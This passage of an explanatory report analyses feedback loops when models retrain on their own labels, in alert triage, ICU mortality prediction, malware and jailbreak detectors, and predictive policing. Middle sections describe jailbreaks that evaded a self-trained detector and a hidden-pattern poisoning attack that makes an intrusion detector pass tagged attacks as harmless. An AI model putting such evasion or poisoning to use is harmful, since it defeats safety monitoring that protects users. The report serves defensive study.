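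Beam search exceeded the version of the limit for a given number of rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because beam search doesn't guarantee that δ stays constant, but it shows the risk of estimating δ from the first model alone, as all of these experiments did.

Growing bias can also look like progress. About 23% of the human-written endings were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. Under beam search the figure fell to 11.5%, further from the human baseline. Fewer toxic sentences are welcome, but a SOC manager might also welcome a steady fall in reported attacks, even if the model were missing more of them.

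Training the model five times as long on the same text, to overfit it, cut the final number of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. But the completions were less coherent, and the share of five-word sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

### A worked example for alert triage

The same arithmetic applies to a simplified SOC. Suppose 20% of alerts come from real attacks, close to the share in ALERT-BENCH. Engineers retrain the triage model each month on only that month's alerts. The share of alerts each model flags as attacks is 1 percentage point lower than the share in its training data. A random 10% of labels are independent of the model, and the rest are the current model's verdicts.

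Let D be the number of points by which a model under-reports attacks. The first model learns from independent labels alone, so D = 1. In the next training set, 10% of the labels have no deviation and 90% have a deviation of D, and the new model adds its own point:

D(next) = 0.9D + 1.

The sequence begins 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44. The tenth model is off by about 6.5 percentage points and reports an attack rate of 13.5%. D approaches 10, where 0.9D + 1 equals D, which matches the theorem's limit. At that limit, the model would report half the true attack rate.

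| Independent labels | Rule for the next model | Deviation of the tenth model | Long-run value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5D + 1 | 2.0 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 0.9D + 1 | 6.5 points | 10 points |
| 5% | 0.95D + 1 | 8.0 points | 20 points |
| 1% | 0.99D + 1 | 9.6 points | 100 points |

With 1% independent labels, the formula's limit is 100 points, which is impossible. The model would report no attacks by its 23rd version, so the assumption of a constant one-point error would have to fail by then. The limit stops being informative once it reaches the true attack rate, which in this example happens when independent labels fall to 5%. The problem is hard to detect in the early rounds, because the tenth model is only about three points worse with 1% independent labels than with 10%.

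An engineer who compares each model with its own training data sees nothing unusual, because the gap is one point every time, from the first model to the tenth. But the tenth model's training data is already 5.5 points too low, so its output is 6.5 points too low. Keeping the old data slows the growth of the error. If each month brought as many alerts as the first training set held, and nobody deleted any, the tenth model would be about 2.6 points off, but the long-run limit would still be 10 points.

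A fixed one-point error makes no sense where attacks are rarer than one alert in a hundred. A proportional error works for any rate. If each model reports a fraction r fewer attacks than its training data contains, and a share a of the labels is independent, the reported rate settles at

(1 − r) × a ÷ [1 − (1 − r)(1 − a)]

of the true rate. With r at 5%, that is 66% of the true rate if 10% of labels are independent, and 16% if 1% are. With none, it falls to zero. These are averages, and small samples can depart a long way from them. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a random 1% sample of 10,000 alerts will include an attack about once in every hundred rounds.

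### Errors that become the record

An overall rate doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) followed individual labels instead. They use "error amplification" to mean that a model gets worse when it is updated on data that its own predictions have corrupted. Their main example is a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts a death, doctors may replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The record then shows a death, so the wrong prediction looks correct and the next model learns from it.

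Their simulations apply a simple label-flipping rule, in which 1 stands for death and 0 for survival:

- If the patient would have died anyway, the record says 1.
- If the patient would have survived and the model predicted survival, the record says 0.
- If the patient would have survived and the model predicted death, the record says 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0.

The probability p reflects both how often people follow a wrong prediction and how often following it produces the outcome. Most of the experiments assume the worst case, a fully autonomous system, by setting p to 1.

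*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first of these simulations. It used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. The labels were flipped only in the simulation, so the researchers could still score every model on the real outcomes.

With clean labels, models retrained every year clearly outperformed a model trained on the first two years of data and not updated since 1997. With flipped labels, retraining on two decades of new patients made the model worse than leaving it unchanged.

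False predictions of death also became more common, even though the researchers reset the model's threshold after each update to keep the rate at 20% of survivors. They measured that rate on the recorded labels, which now listed some survivors as deaths. The true rate therefore exceeded 20% and kept rising, while a common measure of overall performance stayed stable.

The false-positive rate (the share of survivors who were predicted to die) rose more slowly in runs where simulated doctors followed the model's prediction between 50% and 90% of the time and otherwise used their own judgement. The doctors' own error rate mattered much less than the model's.

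In the 2022 experiments, the choice of which errors to correct also mattered. One model started with a false-positive rate of 20%, and a random half of its errors entered the record. Another started at 10%, and all of its errors did. Both corrupted about the same number of labels in the first update, yet the model with random corrections deteriorated considerably less. Adam and colleagues explain that a stricter threshold removes only errors near the threshold, while random correction also removes some that the model makes with high confidence. If this carries over to triage, reviewing a random selection of closed alerts should protect the training data better than reviewing only the doubtful ones.

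Corrupted labels are hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried three automatic methods for spotting them, including dropping the examples the model was least confident about. On income data, the methods found randomly flipped labels better than chance, but had more trouble finding those flipped by a model's errors. On credit data, none of them could find the model's errors better than chance. Random mistakes tend to stand out from similar cases, but a model's mistakes resemble one another and can look like a genuine pattern in the archive.

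### From intensive care to missed attacks

In the intensive-care example, only false predictions of death corrupt the record. Adam and colleagues assume in the 2020 paper that a patient who will die regardless of treatment still dies if the model predicts survival, so the record shows that the prediction was wrong. In alert triage, missed attacks corrupt the record instead, because they enter the archive as "harmless". False alarms go to an analyst, who can correct them.

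The 2022 paper covers this reversal by arguing from symmetry that the same results hold if false negatives flip labels instead of false positives. In triage, every harmless alert and every escalated attack then keeps its correct label. An attack that the model closes gets the label "harmless" with probability p, which is now the chance that nobody discovers the attack later.

The symmetry holds algebraically, since it only swaps the names of the two classes. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because attacks are much rarer than deaths in intensive care. With p = 1 and a false-positive rate of 20%, the simulation would flip 18% of all labels in its first update and raise the recorded death rate from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would notice. Among the 1,000 backup-account alerts described earlier, the six missed attacks flip only 0.6% of the labels. A SOC could easily mistake that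 change for a year with few attacks, even though the next model loses most of its examples of real attacks.

The simulations also give every error the same chance of entering the record. In a SOC, unnoticed attacks are the most likely to keep a wrong label, so retraining would harm detection of quiet attacks the most, even if p were low on average.

Whether a high p is realistic depends on who makes the decision. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. That objection is reasonable in a hospital ward, where doctors see the patient and can disagree, but it has less force for automatic alert closure, where the system carries out its own verdict.

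### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A model's correct predictions can also corrupt its labels. If it warns that a patient is likely to die and doctors save the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm unless the record includes what the doctors did. The next model, trained on records without that information, learns that similar patients are safe. Adam and colleagues exclude this case from error amplification because it starts with a correct prediction and needs different remedies.

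Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, illustrate it with influenza. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, infections fall, and a new assessment based on the later data suggests that vaccination is unnecessary. In their notation, the first model estimates E[Y | X], the risk of outcome Y for a person with characteristics X. Its replacement estimates

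E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

the risk when people have already seen the first model's score, ρ₀, and acted on it. If the new model replaces the old one, the conditions under which its estimates were correct disappear.

They then studied what happens when engineers repeat this replacement many times. A higher score leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk that the next model finds, so the scores move up and down. As an invented illustration, suppose the risk is 80% when nobody intervenes, and that

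next score = 0.8 × (1 − c × current score),

where c measures how strongly staff respond. With a moderate response of c = 0.5, the scores run 0.80, 0.48, 0.61, 0.56 and settle near 0.57. At that point the model correctly predicts the risk that remains after people respond to its own prediction. With a stronger response of c = 1.25, the first warning prevents all harm and the next model reports no risk. Staff then stop intervening, the harm returns, and the scores alternate between 0.80 and 0 indefinitely.

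Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns occur in general, even if every model fits its data perfectly. Scores converge when staff response and risk change gently enough, and oscillate when the combined effect is too strong. The scores don't settle at 80%, the risk if staff do nothing, in either case. They also construct a case in which a better method of fitting the model leads to worse predictions in use. Their main analysis assumes new people each round, with the same distribution of risks, but they note that the same dynamics arise when a model scores the same people every round and the interventions are permanent.

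Vaid and colleagues used simulations with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to measure how quickly this can harm a model. They use the term "label inversion" for a recorded outcome that changes because of a model. In one simulation, doctors acted on 5% of the model's correct predictions of death and prevented those deaths. After the model was retrained once, with its threshold still set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it correctly identified as safe fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, and performance levelled off after two or three rounds.

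Successful treatment accounts for only part of this loss. The same simulation also turned 1% of correctly predicted survivors into deaths, to represent neglect of patients the model rated as safe. Survivors greatly outnumber deaths, so even 1% of them could add many wrong labels.

One model's success can affect another model's labels too. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data for a later mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When doctors prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, the data contained 185 fewer deaths. The mortality model then correctly identified 54% of survivors instead of 63%.

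In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid calls the findings "equally applicable outside of health care settings". That claim needs qualifying for alert triage, because Vaid and colleagues' own paper separates diagnostic models from prognostic ones. An intervention can change the future outcome that a prognosis predicts, but no later action can make a diagnosis false, because a diagnosis concerns the present or past. Whether an intruder signed in at 02:14 is a diagnostic question, and resetting the backup account's password afterwards doesn't change the answer.

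The problem returns if the SOC records damage instead of intrusion. Suppose the model escalates the backup-account alert, an analyst blocks the account within minutes, and the intruder takes nothing. If the analyst closes the ticket as "no impact" and the training software converts that to "harmless", the archive mislabels a correctly detected attack. In intensive care, wrong warnings add deaths to the record and successful ones prevent deaths, so the two effects partly offset. With this SOC's labelling, missed and stopped attacks both enter the archive as harmless, and a model that detects more attacks in time causes more stopped attacks to be mislabelled.

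## Security detectors that retrain on their own labels

Some security systems are designed to retrain on their own labels. In pseudo-labelling, also called self-training, a detector labels new files or network traffic, keeps the labels with the highest confidence, and trains on them as if a person had supplied them. In the simplest version, a class becomes the label if the model gives it a probability at or above a single threshold, τ, and otherwise the case stays unlabelled. In a ticket archive, by contrast, every closure becomes a label, however doubtful it was.

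Engineers use pseudo-labels because attacks change faster than people can label them. A typical analyst can review about 80 samples a day, according to Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, recommend estimating a detector's "shelf life", the time before it needs complete retraining. Most of the research concerns malware (malicious software) detectors, which classify files and don't investigate alerts as language-model agents do.

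### A monthly update in ADAPT

The algorithm that Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe begins with files that people have labelled as malware or harmless. Engineers train a first model on them. Each month the system then does the following:

1. The current model gives every new file a probability of being malware.
2. The system sets one confidence threshold for malware and another for harmless files.
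3. Files above either threshold get the matching label. The rest stay unlabelled.
4. The system makes altered copies of the labelled files by swapping in features from other files of the same class. It discards a copy if the current model would label it differently.
5. It also blends random pairs of files and their labels, a technique called mixup, which makes the model less overconfident.
6. It retrains the model on the original human-labelled files, the newly labelled ones, and the altered and blended copies.

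Malware changes more than harmless software does, partly because its authors try to evade detection, so models tend to be less sure about it. ADAPT therefore adjusts each threshold separately:

updated threshold = λ × average confidence this month + (1 − λ) × base threshold.

For one model, the best base thresholds on a set of Android apps were 0.70 for malware and 0.97 for harmless files. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the files the model classifies as malware have an average probability of 0.65 this month. The malware threshold falls to 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.69. A file with a 72% probability of being malware gets the label "malware", while a file with a 95% probability of being harmless gets no label.

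With these thresholds, and on the same apps, ADAPT labelled a much larger share of harmless files as malware than of malware as harmless. The first share grew over time, especially after four years. When a SOC records every automatic closure as "harmless", the wrong labels this produces are instead attacks marked as harmless. In the simulated alert pipeline described earlier, a confidence of 0.7 was enough to close an alert.

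The table gives results for XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged files that are malware and the share of malware that the detector flags.

| Test files | F1, never retrained | F1, retrained on own labels (ADAPT) | F1, retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
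| Windows programs, 2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

ADAPT helped most on the Android apps, where the never-retrained model did worst, but retraining on true labels also had its largest advantage over ADAPT there. On the 2020–2021 apps, ADAPT reduced the share of malware missed from 65.6% to 56.6%, while retraining on true labels reduced it to 41.2%. On the older apps, missed malware fell from 42.7% to 22.2%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. ADAPT slightly outperformed retraining on true labels on the 2018 Windows programs, probably because it used the altered and blended copies, which the true-label model didn't.

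The method also needed human labels beyond those in the first training set. For four of the five datasets, Alam and colleagues tuned the thresholds on labelled data from a second period, which lasted six months for the Android apps.

### Self-poisoning in DroidEvolver

Earlier attempts to retrain detectors on their own labels often made them worse. *DroidEvolver* (2019) introduced an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels and "without any human involvement". It combines five simple linear models by a weighted vote. When one model differs from the vote, the system retrains it to agree with the others. Because the system compares the models only with one another, it cannot detect an error that most of them share.

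In later tests with a more realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly and severely. Researchers call this self-poisoning, a form of error amplification in which the model also becomes more confident in its mistakes.

In *MORPH*, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) tested DroidEvolver++, an improved version of DroidEvolver, on Android apps from 2020 and 2021, with and without its self-updating. The updates lowered its F1 score by 2.65%. Its average F1 was 23.3%, compared with 53.8% for their own system, MORPH, which also learns from its own labels.

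MORPH uses a neural network and keeps the original human-labelled files in every update. It adds equal numbers of presumed malware and presumed harmless files, accepting malware labels at a confidence of 0.6 but harmless labels only when they are among the most confident. Self-labelling raised its F1 by 4.07% on the Android apps and 0.83% on Windows programs, though slight self-poisoning appeared towards the end of the Android test. Because MORPH differs from DroidEvolver++ in several ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

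Self-poisoning can make a detector raise more false alarms or miss more malware. The ADAPT experiments included an adaptive random forest, which updates itself one file at a time and doesn't keep the original training data. On the 2018 Windows programs, it flagged 91.8% of harmless files as malware. On the PDF files, it raised almost no false alarms but missed 80% of the malware, while an ordinary random forest that was never updated missed 3.3%.

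Access to the original human labels seems to matter over long periods. When Alam and colleagues ran ADAPT without those labels on the 2013–2018 Android apps, it slightly outperformed the never-retrained model for 18 months. Over a longer period, its average F1 was 61.2%, compared with 66.5% for the never-retrained model over the full test.

### Weekly self-training on jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, report the clearest success. Their detector looks for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The test data contained about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated from February to December 2023. People labelled the first month's prompts. Every week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far, including the labels that were doubtful.

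At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks. A detector retrained weekly on true labels caught the same share, and one trained only on the first month caught 95.8%. However, setting the score threshold to produce exactly 0.1% false alarms requires true labels, which an operator relying on self-training would mostly lack.

The advantage shrank when the detector started with less data, and disappeared when it was also updated rarely. These results are for a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, because the self-trained detector that started with one week of data could not reach 0.1%.

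| Initial human labels | Retraining | Caught, never retrained | Caught, own labels | Caught, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Two attempts to save computing power also removed the benefit. At a 1% false-alarm rate, retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data reduced the catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as never retraining. When the researchers retrained only the model's final layer, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks with true labels but 95.6% with its own labels, compared with 96.4% if never retrained. They ran each variation once, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

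The dataset suited self-training in one respect, because new jailbreak templates appeared among many familiar ones. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests and sampled by popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. If it had then retrained on its own labels, it would have learned to treat most of these attacks as ordinary requests.

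A second method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It combines the suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful requests and checks whether a chatbot answers them. This tests what the prompt does, so it doesn't depend on the detector's earlier labels.

### When self-training helps

Initial accuracy and the speed of change both appear in a theorem by Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), which Alam and colleagues extend to malware. In simplified form,

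loss after an update ≤ 2 ÷ (1 − ρR) × loss before it + other terms.

The loss measures the model's error, including near misses, on a scale from 0 to 1. ρ is the distance between the old data and the new, and R limits the model's complexity. The result holds only if ρR is below 1. The other terms are the lowest loss any model of this kind could reach on the new data, and a penalty that shrinks as the number of new cases grows.

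Even with no change in the data, the multiplier is 2. If the first model has a loss of 1% and ρR is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.5, and after five updates the upper limit on the loss is 98% before counting the other terms. Actual detectors do far better than this worst case, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting performance. It also assumes that the proportion of attacks stays the same, which would not be true during a wave of attacks.

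When a detector retrains more often, the data changes less between updates, but errors have more rounds in which to accumulate. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show which schedule is best. In the jailbreak tests, infrequent updates hurt the detector that started with one week of labels. The detector that started with a month of labels still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month when it was retrained monthly.

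The jailbreak detector received no new human labels after the first month, so the general limit on amplification described earlier would be infinite. The detector still succeeded because its own labels were almost all correct; on data close to its training period, it missed about 0.2% of jailbreaks. A triage agent with Direct-Prompt's miss rate in ALERT-BENCH (40.4%) would start self-training with many wrong labels.

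The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a model classifies 30 of 100 files from a new malware family as malware and 70 as harmless. If every verdict becomes a label, the next model learns that the family is mostly harmless. Now suppose the system keeps only verdicts that pass ADAPT's base confidence thresholds, 0.70 for malware and 0.97 for harmless files. If all 30 malware verdicts pass but only ten harmless verdicts do, the training data gains 30 correct labels and ten wrong ones, and the next model will probably recognise more of the family. Thresholds don't help if the model classifies all 100 files as harmless with high confidence.

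Alam and colleagues likewise argue that MORPH can adapt to a new malware family only after at least some files from that family receive correct labels. They think this explains why MORPH worked better on Windows malware than on Android malware. The Windows dataset had about 100 times as many malicious files per month, so a new family usually included some variants that the model could recognise.

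Self-training can still work when new malware families appear. In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) tested a system on Windows malware from March to December 2024. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the families had not appeared the month before. The system had no labels for the new files, but its accuracy was at most 4% below that of models trained on true labels. It learns from labelled and unlabelled files together before it assigns labels, then drops files that it labelled with low confidence or that are unusual for their class. It worked best with at least 244 files in each class and did worse where some classes had very few. The hospital in the running example has ten backup-account intrusions a year, so it would need more than 24 years to collect 244 examples.

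In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) ask people to label a small set of informative files, retrain the model, and only then let it label the files it classifies with high confidence. The order matters because the model has partly adapted before it labels anything. This method reduced human labelling by up to 90%, with detection comparable to full labelling. The researchers also warn that using the same confidence threshold for both classes favours harmless files, which are usually the majority, and so reduces detection of rare malware.

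In a separate ADAPT experiment on the 2020–2021 Android apps, people labelled 50 files a month, which takes less than a day at 80 samples a day. XGBoost reached an F1 of 62.5% when those files were chosen at random and 81.3% when they were the 50 most uncertain. Adding ADAPT's own labels to the uncertain files raised this only to 81.7%. Labelling uncertain files therefore improved this detector more than labelling random ones, but reviewing only uncertain files misses a model's confident mistakes.

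### Label poisoning by attackers

Attackers can exploit a detector that learns from unlabelled data by sending it material designed to look harmless. If the detector confidently labels it harmless, the next version learns from that label and may be more likely to miss similar attacks. Alam and colleagues describe defending ADAPT against such targeted poisoning as an open problem. The jailbreak experiments don't test such poisoning, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

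Labels from outside the detector can be corrupted too. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers could make antivirus engines label legitimate Android apps as malicious, contaminating the data that other detectors learn from.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), Ariffin, Haris and colleagues measured the effect of label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels of training examples. Their network-intrusion detector learns about new attacks in stages and replays stored examples from earlier stages so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them. The simulated attacker could alter the stored examples but not the model.

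Flipping the stored labels reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. The store held only 1% of the training examples for each class, but the attack changed every label in it, so the result doesn't show that 1% of wrong labels can destroy a detector. A detector with no stored examples scored 0.52%, so the attack had in effect removed the detector's memory. Any operator would notice the drop in accuracy.

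A subtler attack taught the detector to treat a hidden pattern as a sign of harmless traffic. The detector's overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but it classified roughly 95% to 100% of attacks carrying the pattern as harmless. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the detector's store of samples against tampering and periodically rechecking the labels. Amalapuram and colleagues wait before adding new samples to their detector's store so that the labels have time to settle. Waiting helps only if someone corrects the labels in the meantime, and tamper protection does nothing about wrong labels that the detector itself has added.

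## When predictions decide where people look: allocating staff and overtime in a crisis

A record can mislead even if every label in it is correct. On the attention route, a system sends people to certain places, they find incidents there, and those incidents determine where the system sends them next. A place that nobody visits adds nothing to the record, so it looks quiet. This loop requires only that there are too few people to check everywhere.

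The best-studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where patrols go. PredPol, the best-known system, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each area r, it predicts a crime rate at time t of

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over earlier recorded incidents at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the predicted rate, and the effect then fades. θ controls the size of the effect and ω how fast it fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the earthquake analogy: there are seismographs everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens, but the measurement of crime depends heavily on where officers are.

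### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm in 2016 on drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum summarises the work in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016). The algorithm used police records from 2010 to predict the rate of drug crime for each day of 2011 (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*). Lum and Isaac built an objective baseline by combining a national health survey on drug use with population data for the city.

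Estimated drug use was spread widely across Oakland, but recorded drug crime and the areas a predictive policing algorithm picked were mostly in non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. Police who followed the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, according to *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018).

The algorithm copied that disparity from the existing records, without feedback. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added a 20% chance each day that police would discover additional crime in a targeted area, and fed those discoveries back into the algorithm. The predicted odds of crime in targeted areas, relative to the rest of the city, rose well above those in the run without extra discoveries.

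Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that the baseline placed drug use at people's homes, though people don't always take drugs there. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drug crime was the useful test because it could be compared with a health survey, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Her stronger reply is that the feedback result doesn't depend on the baseline. Even if the police started with a representative record, extra discoveries in targeted areas would make it unrepresentative.

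The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the study used no predictions from a working deployment. Two years after the study appeared, PredPol's founders published an analysis of data from their own field trial in Los Angeles. They found about the same arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. It is weak evidence about the feedback loop, because the analysis compared arrests on different days and did not track how patrols concentrated over long use.

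PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and announced no successor when it shut down at the end of 2023. A larger firm, SoundThinking, took over its customers and engineers but said it had bought none of the crime-prediction code, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The Markup also checked 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Plainfield officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. If so, the software could not have created a feedback loop there.

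Predictive policing has continued after the company closed. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a think-tank review, still finds promise in forecasting where crime will occur but describes the results as mixed. US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and tell local police which drivers to stop, according to 404 Media reporting that Cushing and Masnick relay in *predictive policing*.

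### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically where such a loop leads. They imagine one officer who covers two areas, A and B, and an urn that holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day runs as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random. Red sends the officer to A, and black sends the officer to B.
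2. Put the ball back.
3. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to the true rate in that area.
4. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise leave the urn as it is.

The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model assumes, in the police's favor, that the officer never misjudges an incident and finds incidents at the true rate.

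Suppose first that both areas have the same rate, so the officer should split patrols evenly in the long run. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is instead a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls for each area. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With ten of each, A's final share has a 95% chance of lying between about 29% and 71%. An uneven starting record tends to stay uneven, so if A starts with 609 balls and B with 379, A can be expected to get roughly 62% of the patrols indefinitely. If the officer chose the area by tossing a fair coin, the officer could learn from the record that the rates are equal.

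A simulation by Chapman and colleagues fits this result. Crimes were scattered at random, and PredPol's algorithm produced hot spots only when the crimes that patrols found were fed back into it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), who review the simulation in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, caution that sending police to only ten regions may itself have created the hot spots.

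Now suppose that the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%, whatever the starting record. When a new ball enters the urn, the chance that it is red is

n_A × 0.10 ÷ (n_A × 0.10 + n_B × 0.11).

If the officer visits A half the time, 47.6% of new balls come from A, which matches its share of the crime. But if the officer then visits A only 47.6% of the time, A's share of new balls falls to 45.2%. The difference in crime rates is now counted twice, because it affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds, and every later round repeats the error.

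The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and with rates this close it takes extremely long. On the average path, B's record has to grow about 2,000-fold (2¹¹) to halve the ratio of red balls to black. In an urn that keeps every ball, the starting record and early luck will therefore matter far more than the one-point difference in rates.

Discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues tested this by giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, using data from the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on sending every patrol there.

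Residents also report incidents, whether or not an officer is nearby. When these reports counted equally with incidents that patrols found in the same test, the error became much smaller but did not disappear. The limiting formula gives the busier area about 60%.

### A test with Baltimore's crime records

Semsar and colleagues simulated a whole city over 300 days, using crimes recorded in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two ordinary hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on a longer period. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and in four of the eight scenarios residents also reported 40% of crimes to the police.

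Under PredPol, the distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods grew more uneven, relative to crime, in all eight scenarios. The same happened in six scenarios under the one-month map and in three under the long-history map, so replacing the algorithm with a simple map of recent crime would not have removed the loop. Patrols guided by PredPol nevertheless detected the largest average share of crimes in seven scenarios and usually had the smallest average racial gap.

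The bias did not always grow, and its direction varied. When the simulation used records of all crimes, patrols mostly drifted towards White neighbourhoods, but when it used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted more towards Black ones. A racial gap could shrink for a while as patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes in the city, so it can't show how unequal Baltimore's records already were.

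### Dividing overtime between two units

The same arithmetic applies to staff hours. As an invented illustration, suppose the hospital in the running example faces a wave of intrusions and pays for one extra investigation shift a night. An AI agent assigns the shift to the clinics' computers or the laboratories', in proportion to the incidents on record. A shift finds an incident 10% of the time in the clinics and 11% of the time in the laboratories. The clinics should therefore get 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.11) = 47.6% of the shifts.

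Staff in both units also report incidents at the true rates, regardless of where the investigator is. Let w be the weight of these independent reports in the agent's record, and 1 − w the weight of the investigator's finds. If x is the clinics' share of shifts, the system settles where new entries arrive in the same proportion as old ones:

x = [(1 − w) × 0.10x + w × 0.10] ÷ [(1 − w) × (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)) + w × 0.21].

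The limiting formula from Ensign and colleagues solves this equation in two steps. The first compares the independent reports with the difference in finds:

κ = w × (0.10 + 0.11) ÷ [(1 − w) × (0.11 − 0.10)].

The clinics' long-run share is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − 0.476κ].

With w at 10%, κ is 0.021 ÷ 0.009 = 2.33, and x is 1.667 − √(2.778 − 1.111) = 0.376. The last column of the table shows the average path from an even split until the record is ten times its original size.

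| Weight of independent reports | κ | Clinics' long-run share (47.6% deserved) | Clinics' share after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 2.33 | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| 1% | 0.212 | 9.0% | 44.7% |

The loop does almost no harm when independent reports get half the weight, but when they get only 1%, the clinics eventually lose four fifths of the hours they deserve. The three cases still look nearly alike after the record has grown tenfold, so an early check could easily miss the difference. If old entries fade by 1% a day and the size of the record is steady, the average path moves as far in about 230 days as it would during that tenfold growth.

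Counting finds would not reveal the problem either. The deserved split produces about 10.5 finds per 100 shifts, and sending every shift to the laboratories produces 11, so a manager who judges the agent by incidents found per shift would see a slight improvement as the clinics disappear from the rota. The improvement would be real if finds were the only goal and the rates never changed. But leaving out the clinics does harm if their rate rises to 30% and no investigator is there to notice, or if patients depend on somebody looking at both units.

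Two effects can counteract this feedback loop. An investigator's presence may prevent incidents, which would lower the number of finds in the busier unit and shift hours back to the other. Each additional investigator also finds fewer new incidents. The Baltimore simulation assumes that one officer finds 50% of the crimes in a neighbourhood, two find 75% and four find 94%. The urn model has a single officer and no prevention, so it leaves out both effects.

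### Correcting for where people looked

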